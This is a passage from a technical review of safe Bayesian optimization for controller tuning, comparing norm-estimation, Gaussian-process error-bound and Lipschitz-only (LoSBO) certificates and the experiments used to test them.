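To test the estimate, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and added random samples one at a time. The estimate fell below the true norm for two of the functions, while γ = 0.1 allows about 20. This result is reassuring about the statistics and suggests that the gap in the proof did no harm in this test.

However, the test functions closely resemble the estimator's random functions. Both are sums of the same kernel centred on random inputs. The main difference is that the test functions have smaller norms, which makes the test easier. Before any data are available, the estimator's functions have a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13, and the 922nd smallest of 1,000 norms is about 17. No test function had a norm above 10, so the estimate starts out too high for all of them. Norms above 30 are extremely rare for the estimator's functions.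 Tokmak and colleagues point out that their settings allow norms of up to 500, but a norm of 500 would require all 500 kernels to have the same centre and the largest possible coefficient.

A harder test would use functions with larger norms or a different structure, such as a score that drops sharply at a stability limit. The structure matters because, in Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe's test of a wrong kernel, the failures did not show up when the functions were random sums of kernels.

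SafeOpt did badly on the function of norm 5 from the first section with both B = 1 and B = 25. The successor stayed safe and found the optimum on the same function. But this function too is a random sum of kernels, and B = 1 is five times too small and B = 25 five times too large. Only the successor used local cubes, and it explored less well when Tokmak and colleagues switched them off. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from estimating the norm.

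The six simulated control tasks are more informative because nobody constructed their score functions from kernels. Tokmak and colleagues first trained a controller for each task by reinforcement learning. They then changed the simulated physics, for example by lengthening the pole in a balancing task or adding wind to a lunar landing. The successor tuned a constant correction to the controller's outputs. This correction had one parameter for the cart pole and the mountain car, two for the swimmer and the lunar lander, six for the half cheetah and eight for the ant.

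The method improved the score in all six tasks without an unsafe experiment. SafeOpt often violated the safety threshold with a small norm, and with a large one it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early. In the six- and eight-parameter tasks, SafeOpt hardly explored even with the small norm, because its grid was too coarse.

On the real pendulum, PACSBO stayed safe over 15 samples and its successor over 30 iterations. This shows that the algorithms can work on hardware, but it is weak evidence for the 0.891 probability. If each run had an 11% chance of an unsafe experiment, six runs in a row would all be safe about half the time.

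### One shared distribution

The guarantee assumes that at every iteration, given the data so far, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The user needs to be able to draw from this distribution but does not need a formula for it.

Tokmak and colleagues concede that f is fixed, that nobody has access to the process that produced it, and that their random functions impose a prior on f. They write that they "essentially are in the Bayesian setting".

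They also defend the assumption by arguing that mixing Bayesian and frequentist methods is common and that SafeOpt's known norm bound is prior knowledge too. Their version at least allows the bound to change with the data, and a user can choose J and A large enough to cover a wide range of functions.

The last two points are somewhat persuasive. A user who guesses B = 1.5 for |x| and never reconsiders it is worse off than one whose estimate must exceed the lower bound from the samples. But the data correct only that lower bound. Making J and A larger to be safe is much like making B larger, and it also makes the search overcautious. J and A may also be harder to choose than B, since few engineers have a view on how large the coefficients of 500 randomly placed kernels should be.

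The two assumptions also support different guarantees. SafeOpt's applies to the particular function being tuned, provided that B is valid for it, whereas under the shared-distribution assumption the probability of 0.9 is an average over many functions. If a manufacturer tuned thousands of pendulums whose score functions varied like the random ones, it could expect about one bound in thirteen to be too low at any given iteration.

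An engineer with one machine has one fixed function, and for that function the bound can hold much more or less often than the stated 90%. The function |x| with the tent has a norm of 2.21. After the nine samples, the estimate with A = 0.1 is close to 1.59 whichever random functions are drawn, so the bound is too low nearly every time. With A = 1 it is right nearly every time.

A further difficulty is that the assumption has to hold again after each new reading. Even if f had been drawn by exactly this recipe before the first experiment, the readings would generally carry information about the rest of the function, and the algorithm does not use most of it. For example, a flat set of readings and a wildly varying one, taken at the same inputs, lead to the same distribution of random remainders.

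In 2026, Wenzel, Tokmak and colleagues grouped this approach with methods that treat the target function as random. They consider this setting unsuitable for many control applications, where the function is fixed but unknown.

### Later work

Later research on safe tuning does not always estimate the norm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) returns to assuming a known bound B that holds for every agent at every iteration. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) also assume that the norm is known, and use the scenario approach to bound the measurement noise instead.

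The shared-distribution assumption is much easier to justify for noise, because an engineer can repeat one safe experiment many times and record how the readings scatter, whereas a machine has only one score function to observe. To cover all iterations, Tokmak and colleagues reduce the permitted κ at iteration t to 6κ/(π²t²), and these values add up to κ. The norm estimate lacked this kind of division. But they do not divide the probability that a noise value exceeds its bound, so this risk can still accumulate over a run.

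Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm at all. They describe the earlier guarantees as marginal with respect to the unknown function, meaning that the probabilities average over possible functions, and they model the function as random from the start. The user chooses basis functions and a distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm then generates random functions that fit the readings and uses their lowest and highest values at each input as the error band. This also works for functions with jumps, which the usual kernels rule out.

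A band needs more random functions than a single norm does, because it has two ends at every grid point. In an example with 1,000 grid points, the standard scenario theorem required 21,338 functions for a band that contains the unknown function with probability 0.9, at a confidence of 0.999. Only a few of these functions touch the band and so determine its shape. A newer theorem that takes this into account required 674 functions.

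The new algorithm tuned the same pendulum for 20 iterations without an unsafe experiment. Its safety theorem is weaker than the one from 2025 because it guarantees only that each individual experiment is safe, with probability at least 0.9 under the same settings. Tokmak and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the chosen distribution, which in general is not the exact Bayesian posterior, and they leave the effect of a wrong choice to future work.

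## Replacing the norm with a Gaussian process prior and a Lipschitz constant

The tuning algorithm that Tokmak and colleagues published in 2026 avoids the RKHS norm by treating the unknown function f as random, but it has to simulate hundreds of functions for every error band. A formula can replace the simulation if the user assumes that f is a draw from a Gaussian process (GP). Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) derived one in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assuming that the GP has mean zero and a known kernel, and that the noise is independent and Gaussian with a known variance λ. Their error bound contains a Lipschitz constant instead of the RKHS norm, which it could not use because GP draws typically lie outside the kernel's own RKHS.

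The reason for avoiding the norm is that a valid bound is hard to find. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

### From single inputs to the whole domain

The derivation starts at a single input x. Given the data, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so

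P(|f(x) - μ(x)| > √β · σ(x)) ≤ exp(-β/2).

This step needs no B, because the prior already determines how far f(x) is likely to be from the prediction.

Next, we lay a grid of M points over the domain. The probability that the band fails at one or more of them is at most M·exp(-β/2). Setting this bound equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives β = 2 ln(M/δ).

The last step covers the inputs between grid points. Suppose that every x has a grid point x' within a distance τ. Between x' and x, the function changes by at most L_f·τ, the prediction by at most L_μ·τ, and the standard deviation by at most some amount ω(τ). Adding these changes to the band at x' gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 - δ,

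|f(x) - μ(x)| ≤ √β(τ) · σ(x) + γ(τ) for all x in the domain,

where

β(τ) = 2 ln(M(τ)/δ)

γ(τ) = (L_f + L_μ)·τ + √β(τ) · ω(τ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| τ | largest distance from any input to the nearest grid point | the user's choice |
| M(τ) | smallest number of points in such a grid | computed from the domain |
| L_k | largest slope of the kernel when one of its inputs moves | computed from the kernel |
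| L_μ | L_k · √N · ‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖, for N readings y | computed from the data |
| ω(τ) | √(2τL_k · (1 + N · ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ · max k)) | computed from the data |
| L_f | Lipschitz constant of f | assumed, or derived from the prior |
| k, λ | kernel of the GP and variance of the noise | assumed |

The grid is virtual. Nobody measures anything at its points, and only their number enters the formula.

*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) restates the theorem with an extra factor of τ in the Lipschitz constant of σ². This multiplies ω(τ) by √τ, making it 10,000 times too small when τ = 10⁻⁸. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) builds a control result on the 2021 version and repeats the error. The 2019 proof has the correct form, so the 2019 paper is the better starting point for implementing the bound.

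The two assumptions about f also conflict somewhat. For a smooth kernel, a draw from the prior has some probability of exceeding any fixed slope, so a user who assumes both the prior and a fixed L_f is restricting the prior to its flatter draws. If the inputs were chosen in advance, the Gaussian correlation inequality implies that this restriction cannot raise the probability that the band fails on the grid.

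The conflict is worse with the exponential kernel of the running example. The kernel itself has a Lipschitz constant (L_k = 1), but its draws are all too jagged to have one, so the theorem cannot cover a whole interval. It still works for a finite list of settings, where the first two steps are enough.

### What the grid costs

On the unit interval, a grid with τ = 10⁻⁴ has 5,000 points. With δ = 0.01, the multiplier √β is √(2 ln 500,000), or about 5.1. On a four-dimensional unit cube with the same spacing along each axis, the grid has 5,000⁴ ≈ 6·10¹⁴ points and the multiplier is about 8.8. The distance τ increases to 2·10⁻⁴, because the centre of a four-dimensional cell is further from its corners. The number of points grows by a factor of more than 10¹¹, but the band widens by only about 70%, because the multiplier depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of points.

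However, τ = 10⁻⁴ is often not small enough. With 81 readings, λ = 0.01 and a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, the formula for ω(τ) gives values up to 0.99, which is as large as the prior standard deviation, so the band is useless. With τ = 10⁻⁸, which Lederer and colleagues use in their simulations, ω(τ) is at most 0.01 and the multiplier on the unit interval is 6.7.

In the running example, suppose the candidate settings are 10,000 points between -1 and 1. The multiplier is then 5.3, and halfway between two of the nine samples the band extends 1.9 to either side, compared with 0.79 for SafeOpt's band with the true norm. A user would need about 60 samples to certify x = 0.875 at the threshold of 0.2. The GP band is so wide because a typical draw from this prior differs from the prediction by about 0.35 halfway between samples, while |x| differs by only 0.007.

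The prior in effect sets a norm bound, so a user who doubts the prior can interpret the same band in terms of that bound. The band is as wide as SafeOpt's would be with B = 4.6, about three times the true norm of |x|. For these nine samples, under the earlier noise assumption, it therefore also contains any fixed function with a norm of up to 4.6, with probability 0.99 over the noise.

The theorem covers one data set. In a search with many experiments, the user has to divide δ among them, for example by giving the N-th experiment 6δ/(π²N²). This division raises the multiplier on the unit interval from 5.1 to 6.4 by the thirtieth experiment. Lederer and colleagues use such a division to prove that the error bound tends to zero as readings accumulate, if σ shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(ln N) everywhere. The norm-based bounds they compare it with require σ to shrink faster.

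### A Lipschitz constant from the kernel

Lederer and colleagues point out that engineers can often get L_f from a simplified physical model. If they can't, the prior supplies a value that holds with probability 1 - δ_L. The argument uses the fact that the slope of a GP draw is itself a GP draw, whose kernel is the mixed second derivative of k. An inequality due to Dudley bounds the expected maximum of such a draw, and the Borell-TIS inequality limits how far the actual maximum can exceed the expected one. With one input, the result is

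L_f = s · √(2 ln(2/δ_L)) + 12√6 · max{s, √(r·L')},

where s is the largest standard deviation of the slope, r is the width of the domain and L' is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. The theorem requires k to have continuous derivatives up to the fourth order.

The formula gives a very conservative Lipschitz constant. For the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 on the unit interval and δ_L = 0.01, it gives 38. Rice's formula, a standard estimate of how often a random curve crosses a given level, suggests that draws exceed a slope of about 3 with probability 0.01. In their own test, Lederer and colleagues found that the formula's value was 10 to 100 times too high. The overestimate hardly affects the error bound, because L_f is multiplied by τ. Making the grid 100 times finer compensates for an L_f that is 100 times too high and raises the multiplier only from 5.1 to 6.0.

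The formula uses the kernel, the domain and δ_L but none of the readings, so L_f adds no evidence about the machine. Every machine modelled with the same three inputs gets the same L_f. Halving the kernel's length-scale raises L_f from 38 to 104 with no new measurements. If the kernel allows too little variation, the L_f derived from it will tend to be too low as well, so comparing L_f with the kernel cannot reveal the mistake.

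In the 2021 paper, Lederer and colleagues also use slope bounds in reverse, to adjust the prior to an engineer's knowledge. The engineer might specify a value that the steepest slope has at least a 1% chance of exceeding. When fitting the kernel, the algorithm then rejects any combination of length-scale and signal variance for which the formula gives a slope below that value. They do the same for the function's largest and smallest values.

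The formula's conservatism matters here. For the kernel just described, a version of the formula for the largest upward slope gives 31, while the largest upward slope of a draw exceeds 2.7 with probability 0.01. A prior that is more than ten times too flat can therefore pass the check. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

One of their tests shows why such a check is needed. The function, (1 - tanh(100x₂))·x₁ on a square from -4 to 4 in both directions, is practically zero in the upper half and equals 2x₁ in the lower half, where it reaches ±8. All 20 readings come from the upper half, so the best-fitting kernel describes a function that is flat everywhere. Over 1,000 repetitions, the constraints clearly reduced the part of the square where the error band failed. But the limits supplied for the test were the function's true extremes, ±8 for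 its values and 400 for its steepest slope, so the improvement came from knowing these limits and not from the readings.

### Simulated controllers

Both papers apply the error bound to a controller that makes a system follow a planned path. Part of the system's acceleration is an unknown function f of its state. The controller subtracts the prediction μ of f and uses feedback to correct deviations from the path. The feedback eventually keeps the deviation below the largest error of μ divided by a number that grows with the controller's gains. The uniform error bound therefore gives a region around the path that the system should not leave once it has settled.

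In their first simulation, Lederer and colleagues used f(x) = 1 - sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + exp(-x₂)) and 81 readings that covered only part of the path. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = δ_L = 0.01, the multiplier is about 9.6. The guaranteed region was small near the readings and large elsewhere, and the actual deviation also grew where the region was large. Lederer and colleagues call the bound rather conservative. In a similar 2021 test with up to 10,000 readings, both the guaranteed region and the actual deviation shrank as the number of readings rose.

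The second simulation is a robot arm with two joints. Its state is two angles and two speeds, and the 81 readings cover about 1% of the four-dimensional domain. The multiplier is about 13. After a short initial phase, the simulated arm remained in the guaranteed region. Lederer and colleagues repeat this in the 2021 paper with readings from about 5% of the domain and with higher gains. They mention an experiment with a robotic manipulator in the introduction, but this is also a simulation. In both versions, they assume that L_f is known.

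These results show that the bound is computable and can be tight enough for a controller to use. They are weak evidence for the stated 99% probability, because that probability refers to functions drawn from the prior and the test functions were fixed formulas. With a multiplier of 9 or 13, the band could also contain the test function even if the prior were considerably wrong.

### Unknown kernel parameters

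The theorem assumes that the user knows the kernel's parameters, but most users fit them to the readings. With few readings, short and long length-scales can explain the readings about equally well, so the fitted length-scale may be too long.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) puts a prior on the length-scales as well. It assumes that the true length-scales are a sample from this prior and that f is a sample from the GP with those length-scales. Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution of the length-scales, from which the user takes a lower limit ϑ' and an upper limit ϑ'' that enclose the true values with probability 1 - δ.

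The band then uses the posterior standard deviation for the shortest length-scales, multiplied by

γ · (√β + 2‖y‖/√λ), with γ² = Π ϑᵢ''/ϑᵢ',

where √β is the largest multiplier that any length-scale in the range would need. The factor γ ensures that the band is at least as wide as the band for every length-scale in the range. The term with ‖y‖, the length of the vector of readings, allows for the change in the prediction when the length-scale changes. If the band for known length-scales fails with probability at most ρ, the new band holds with probability at least (1 - δ)(1 - ρ).

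The proved multiplier is far too large to use. For the nine samples of |x|, with λ = 0.01 and length-scales between 0.5 and 2, it is about 88. With 21 inputs and each length-scale known to within a factor of 2, γ alone is about 1,450. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the value is very high, and in their tests they replace the square of the multiplier with 2, which makes the multiplier 1.41. A normal variable falls outside ±1.41 standard deviations about 16% of the time, even if the model is exactly right. Their tests therefore use the theorem's choice of length-scale, but its guarantee does not apply.

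The table shows how often held-out readings fell outside the band in some of these tests.

| Data set | Readings used for training | Capone and colleagues | Best-fitting kernel | Average over kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
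| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not computed |

Their band was never worse than the alternatives. It was much better on the robot data, which shows how misleading a single fitted kernel can be. For the two largest robot data sets, however, they centred the prior for the length-scales on the best-fitting values, and so used the data twice. The band also missed a third of the Boston readings, so it does not guarantee safety. Finally, they simulated a motor-driven arm with one link. With only ten readings, the new method kept the arm's deviation below the required limit in the typical run, and neither alternative did.

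Capone and colleagues see the lack of anything directly comparable for a fixed function with a bounded norm as a strong argument for the Bayesian view. The user can see from a distribution of length-scales which ones to guard against, but Lederer and colleagues' test with the flat upper half shows a limit of this approach. The readings in that test favour priors under which the function hardly varies, and only a prior on the kernel's parameters that already gives enough weight to other possibilities would correct for that.

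### Later refinements

The bound on L_μ can grow in proportion to the number of readings, which forces the user to refine the grid as data accumulate. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) avoids this growth by using a result from Takeno and colleagues (2025). If the kernel is stationary and has four derivatives, then with probability at least 1 - δ the prediction error f - μ is Lipschitz with constant b·√(ln(4ad/δ)). Here d is the number of input variables, and a and b depend on the kernel but not on the readings. This result is plausible because μ is the average of the functions drawn from the posterior, so it should not be much steeper than they are.

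The union bound also adds caution, because it treats neighbouring grid points as separate risks even though the function's values there are nearly identical. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) uses a sequence of increasingly fine grids and counts only the changes from one grid to the next. It integrates the failure probability numerically and caps it at 1, which reduces the leading constant from about 113 in textbook versions of the method to about 2.2. However, its main result bounds the expected maximum of a GP, and an expected value alone cannot certify that a particular setting is safe.

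The 2019 theorem is also used outside control theory. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) applies it to a function that corrects observational estimates with experimental data, again assuming that the function is drawn from a GP and has a Lipschitz constant. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) mentions a variant based on Student-t processes, which is looser but handles outliers better. These results have not replaced the norm bound. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* uses a kernel condition from Lederer's later work to extend its bounds to all inputs, but still assumes a known B.

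### One fixed function

The objection to the shared-distribution assumption also applies to this theorem. The theorem's 99% probability is an average over functions drawn from the prior, so the band can be wrong nearly every time for one fixed machine.

The tent from the earlier examples shows this. Adding it to |x|, subtracting it or leaving it out gives three functions with the same nine samples, but their values at x = 0.625 are 1.125, 0.125 and 0.625. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the user chooses the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.5. With a fine enough grid, the interval at this input is less than 0.4 wide, so it can contain at most one of the three values, and the band fails for at least two of the functions almost regardless of the noise. If the user instead chooses the exponential kernel, with a finite list of settings, the same readings give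 an interval that contains all three values.

The usual reply is that the probability describes the engineer's knowledge, not how the machine came about. Lederer and colleagues take this view, writing that the prior should represent a priori knowledge of the function. An engineer who chose the smoother kernel is then claiming that tents of this kind are practically impossible for this machine. If the GP describes that engineer's knowledge correctly, 99% is the right degree of confidence given the data, even though the function is fixed.

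That defence is coherent, but it depends heavily on the prior. With 5,000 grid points and δ = 0.01, the band can have at most a two-in-a-million probability of failing at each point. An engineer may know roughly how fast a score changes, but is unlikely to know the probability that it deviates by more than five standard deviations. The normal distribution gives a value for that probability, but people choose it largely because it makes the calculations easy.

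Lederer and colleagues also argue that their assumption covers more functions, because the draws from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel make up all continuous functions, while the kernel's RKHS contains only very smooth ones. In fact the draws are smooth with probability 1, and a function such as |x| is only a limit of possible draws. Covering more functions also doesn't make the guarantee stronger for each function, since the guarantee is still an average over the prior.

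*Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a review, concludes that the choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian bounds depends on the application, and that robust safety guarantees call for non-Bayesian bounds. This objection to the Gaussian process prior applies less to a Lipschitz constant derived from the physics of the machine, because that constant describes the machine itself, and some safety guarantees use it without any prior.

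## Using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound for safety

SafeOpt already assumes a Lipschitz constant L. It also needs the norm bound B because its noise assumption doesn't limit the error in a single reading, so it has to infer the function's value at a tested input from all the data together. If the user knows that no reading is off by more than E, they can bound the value much more simply, because a reading of y means that the true value is at least y - E.

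Fiedler and colleagues use this in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), an algorithm in which L and E alone determine which inputs are safe to test. They argue that a certificate should rest only on assumptions that its users can interpret and judge. A Lipschitz constant describes how sensitive the score is to the settings, and a noise bound describes measurement error, both of which engineers already work with. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process model, but only to choose which certified input to test next.

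### The certificate

LoSBO starts from a set of inputs that somebody knows to be safe. After a test at x' with reading y, it adds every input x that satisfies

y - E - L·|x' - x| ≥ h.

These are all the inputs within a distance (y - E - h)/L of x'. With y = 1, h = 0 and E = 0.1, this distance is 0.45 for L = 2 and 0.15 for L = 6.

The proof of safety is by induction. The starting inputs are safe by assumption. Now suppose that the set is safe before some test. The test at x' returns y = f(x') + ε with ε ≤ E, so for every input x that the rule adds,

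f(x) ≥ f(x') - L·|x' - x| = y - ε - L·|x' - x| ≥ y - E - L·|x' - x| ≥ h.

The enlarged set is therefore safe too, and LoSBO chooses the next test from it.

The proof doesn't use probability. If L and E are valid, every test is safe for every possible sequence of errors, including errors that depend on the input or always point the same way. The rule also doesn't use the kernel, the posterior mean or β_t, so a wrong kernel can't make a test unsafe, and f need not lie in the RKHS. The user can change β_t or refit the kernel during the search without losing this guarantee.

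In the running example, the noise bound is E = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is L = 1 and the safety threshold is h = 0.2. After a single reading of 1 at x = 1, LoSBO puts the score there at 0.99 or more, so it certifies every input down to 0.21. SafeOpt's band, computed with the true norm, has its lower end at 0.80, so SafeOpt certifies inputs only down to 0.40.

No other method can certify more inputs as safe from L, E and the readings alone. Let g(x) be the largest value of yᵢ - E - L·|xᵢ - x| over all readings. g never changes faster than L, and if the assumptions hold, it lies within E of every reading. So g could be the true function, and it is below h at every input that this method does not certify.

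Fiedler and colleagues point out that the same proof works under weaker assumptions. The noise bound may vary with the input and over time, and any continuous, increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0 can replace L·|x' - x|. An RKHS norm bound B gives such a φ, which for the exponential kernel is φ(r) = B·√(2 - 2e⁻ʳ), where r is the distance between the inputs. With B set to the true norm of the function |x|, the reading at x = 1 would certify a radius of 0.14 instead of 0.79.

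As a precaution, they also recommend setting E = 2b, where b is the largest possible error. With E = b, LoSBO may test an input whose true score is just above h, and the noisy reading may come out below h. The test is safe, but the reading looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. With E = 2b, every newly certified input scores at least h + b, so its reading can't fall below h.

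### Comparison with SafeOpt

To compare LoSBO with SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the rigorous band and the true norm of 10. They tested two kinds of random functions for the squared-exponential kernel, one noticeably bumpier than the other, and a third kind for a rougher Matérn kernel. They generated 100 one-variable functions of each kind and ran both algorithms 10,000 times on each, with 20 experiments per run. The noise stayed within ±0.01. LoSBO used E = 0.02 and the popular constant β = 2.

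LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt on all three kinds. In the summary for the squared-exponential kernel, 0.018% of LoSBO's runs failed to start, compared with 30.40% of SafeOpt's. Neither algorithm tested an unsafe input. LoSBO's final performance was 90.90% of the maximum, and SafeOpt's was 82.45%.

SafeOpt with β = 2 reached 88.75% in the same test, but 3.95% of its runs were unsafe. LoSBO chooses its experiments just as optimistically, but only from inputs certified as safe, so a confidence band that is too narrow can lead to a wasted experiment but not an unsafe one.

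They then gave both algorithms a wrong model. According to the text, SafeOpt violated the safety threshold in 12.57% of all runs when the length-scale was four times too long, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are incompatible, because the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%. The performance of both algorithms suffered more when the length-scale was five times too short. Using a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions made almost no difference.

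These tests support separating safety from exploration, but they provide little evidence on whether a user can supply L. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. They tested SafeOpt with norms that were too small but never tested LoSBO with an L that was too small.

The starting inputs also made exploration easier. Each run began in the safe interval that contains the function's maximum, and the score stayed at least 0.02 above the threshold h throughout that interval. LoSBO needs such a margin because, with E = 2b, a reading at an input whose score is less than b above h can't certify any new inputs as safe, however often LoSBO repeats the test. SafeOpt could average repeated readings and might be able to explore past such inputs.

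### Searching without a grid

SafeOpt and LoSBO compute their sets of potential maximizers and expanders on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoS-GP-UCB, a variant that doesn't use these sets. It adapts the selection rule of the standard GP-UCB algorithm by testing the certified input with the highest value of μ_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x).

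This works without a grid because each reading certifies a ball around the tested input, and the safe set is the union of these balls. LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately, using a gradient method from several starting points, and tests the best input it finds across all of them. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

Sui and colleagues warned that a safe version of GP-UCB may explore too little. It tests only inputs that might themselves have high values, so it may ignore a mediocre input at the edge of the safe set even when testing it would expand the set. On 100 one-dimensional Matérn functions with 1,000 runs each, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but still better than SafeOpt with the rigorous band. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the optimistic choice of β = 2 prevented the problem.

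They also ran the algorithm 100 times on each of three benchmark functions with two, six and ten inputs, with 100 experiments per run. They compared it only with random search, which is easy to beat. They again took L from a fine grid, although the algorithm was designed to avoid grids. With ten inputs, a grid with only ten points per axis has ten billion points.

The more parameters there are, the more a cautious L increases the number of balls needed to cover the domain. In the example with radii of 0.45 and 0.15, the larger ball has 27 times the volume of the smaller one in three dimensions and 59,049 times in ten. However, the search only needs a path of overlapping balls to a good input, not full coverage of the domain. Along a straight path, the smaller radius requires three times as many steps in any dimension.

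### A car on a test track

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety constraints and tried it on a real car. Each constraint has its own L and E, and the algorithm tests a setting only if the readings certify it for every constraint. (As printed, their rule applies the latest reading to every setting in the safe set and not just to the one that produced it, which could certify unsafe settings. Their proof uses the tested setting, which is evidently what they intended.)

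The task was to tune three parameters of the controller that steers the car along a planned path. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the path. It also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after an artificial disturbance on the straight, because a controller that tracks the path very closely may start to oscillate. The car couldn't conveniently stop after each lap, so the algorithm chose the next setting while the current one was still being driven, and used only completed laps for the certificate.

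Menn and colleagues ran each version of their algorithm 100 times in simulation with one, two and three parameters. Neither their algorithm nor SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints, violated a constraint. Performance was similar, except that choosing settings during the lap improved the results with two and three parameters. Refitting the kernel during the search gave mixed results. They note that refitting had led to safety violations in earlier applications of SafeOpt-MC, whose certificate depends on the kernel.

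On the car, they first tuned one parameter in 15 laps and improved the score by 70%. They then tuned all three in 13 laps and gained about 28% over the new starting point. No lap violated a constraint.

The turning constraint shows how much L and E can restrict a search. The measured margin to the limit is at most 0.2. If the noise bound of 0.1 listed for the simulations also applied on the car, it would use up half of that margin. With the car's Lipschitz constant of 1.5 and each parameter scaled to a range of 1, a lap could then certify a radius of at most 0.067, and the 13 laps could add at most 1.6% of the three-parameter domain to the initial safe set. A 28% improvement from such a small region is respectable, but a much better controller could lie outside it.

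The car experiment also violated the assumed noise bound, because faults in the communication system transmitted some wrong values, which influenced the search. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to these values, but the guarantee does not cover them. A reading that is too high by more than E can lead the method to certify an unsafe setting. The experiment shows only that this did not happen in these 28 laps.

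### Where L comes from

The most serious objection to LoSBO is that L is unknown too. If the tent is subtracted from |x|, the score at 0.625 is 0.125, which is unsafe. A user who still assumes L = 1 would wrongly certify 0.625 as safe from the reading at x = 1. The true L is 6, but the user cannot tell this from the nine samples.

Tokmak and colleagues made the opposite choice, estimating B from data and dropping L. The user then has only B to worry about, but B is less familiar than L. LoSBO removes B from the original SafeOpt, keeps L, and adds a hard noise bound.

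Methods exist for estimating L from measurements, but Fiedler and colleagues reject them for this purpose. The measurements must already be safe, before anyone has a certificate. Using data from past operation would avoid the need for new tests. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) uses this kind of data to estimate Lipschitz constants for the unmodelled part of a system's dynamics, with a high-probability guarantee. But past operation usually covers settings that worked well, while a certificate also needs L to hold beyond the edge of the safe region. If the score falls gently in normal operation and steeply near failure, an L estimated from past data will be too small near failure, where safety depends on it.

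*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. Menn and colleagues did roughly this, estimating the constants for their simulations from a grid of points and domain knowledge, and those for the car from expert knowledge and the simulations. For the turning constraint, they used 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car, without explaining the reduction. They also write that tuning on hardware is necessary because simulation and reality always differ. That difference also affects an L taken from simulation, so one would normally expect the value for the car to include an extra margin.

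A large margin in L slows the expansion of the safe set. Suppose the user in the running example sets L = 6 for |x|, can test any input between -1 and 1, and happens to get exact readings. Each test at the edge of the safe set then extends the set by only a sixth of the remaining distance to 0.21. Certifying x = 0.25 takes 17 tests, compared with one for L = 1. Lederer and colleagues could offset an overestimated L with a finer virtual grid, but in LoSBO an L 10 times too high makes every certified radius 10 times smaller.

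### Noise, exploration and the unused model

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so LoSBO's guarantee does not strictly apply to it. The user can still choose E large enough to cover every error in a run with high probability. For 30 experiments and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, E = 0.034 is large enough with 99% probability, since only errors that make a reading too high can endanger safety. The guarantee then holds with a probability over the noise, not over an imagined population of machines.

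LoSBO's lack of an exploration guarantee is harder to fix. SafeOpt's proof of exploration relies on the model and the safety mechanism working together, and Fiedler and colleagues could not easily adapt it to LoSBO. They suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, but saw no such case in their experiments.

Such a case might arise because LoSBO treats an input as a potential expander only if the upper end of the model's band is high enough there. With a wrong kernel and β = 2, the upper end may lie below the true score, and LoSBO may then ignore an input that would have enlarged the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues reply that the user can increase β without risking safety if the search performs badly. This is a good answer when the user notices the problem, but that can be difficult because a stalled search can look much like a finished one.

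LoSBO also deliberately ignores the model when it computes the safe set. If the readings show a smooth, flat score far above the threshold, the model may confidently predict that the neighbouring region is safe, but the certified radius stays the same. Using the model to enlarge the safe set would need an assumption beyond L and E, and with the usual band that assumption is the norm bound B again.

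### Kernel regression with geometric constraints

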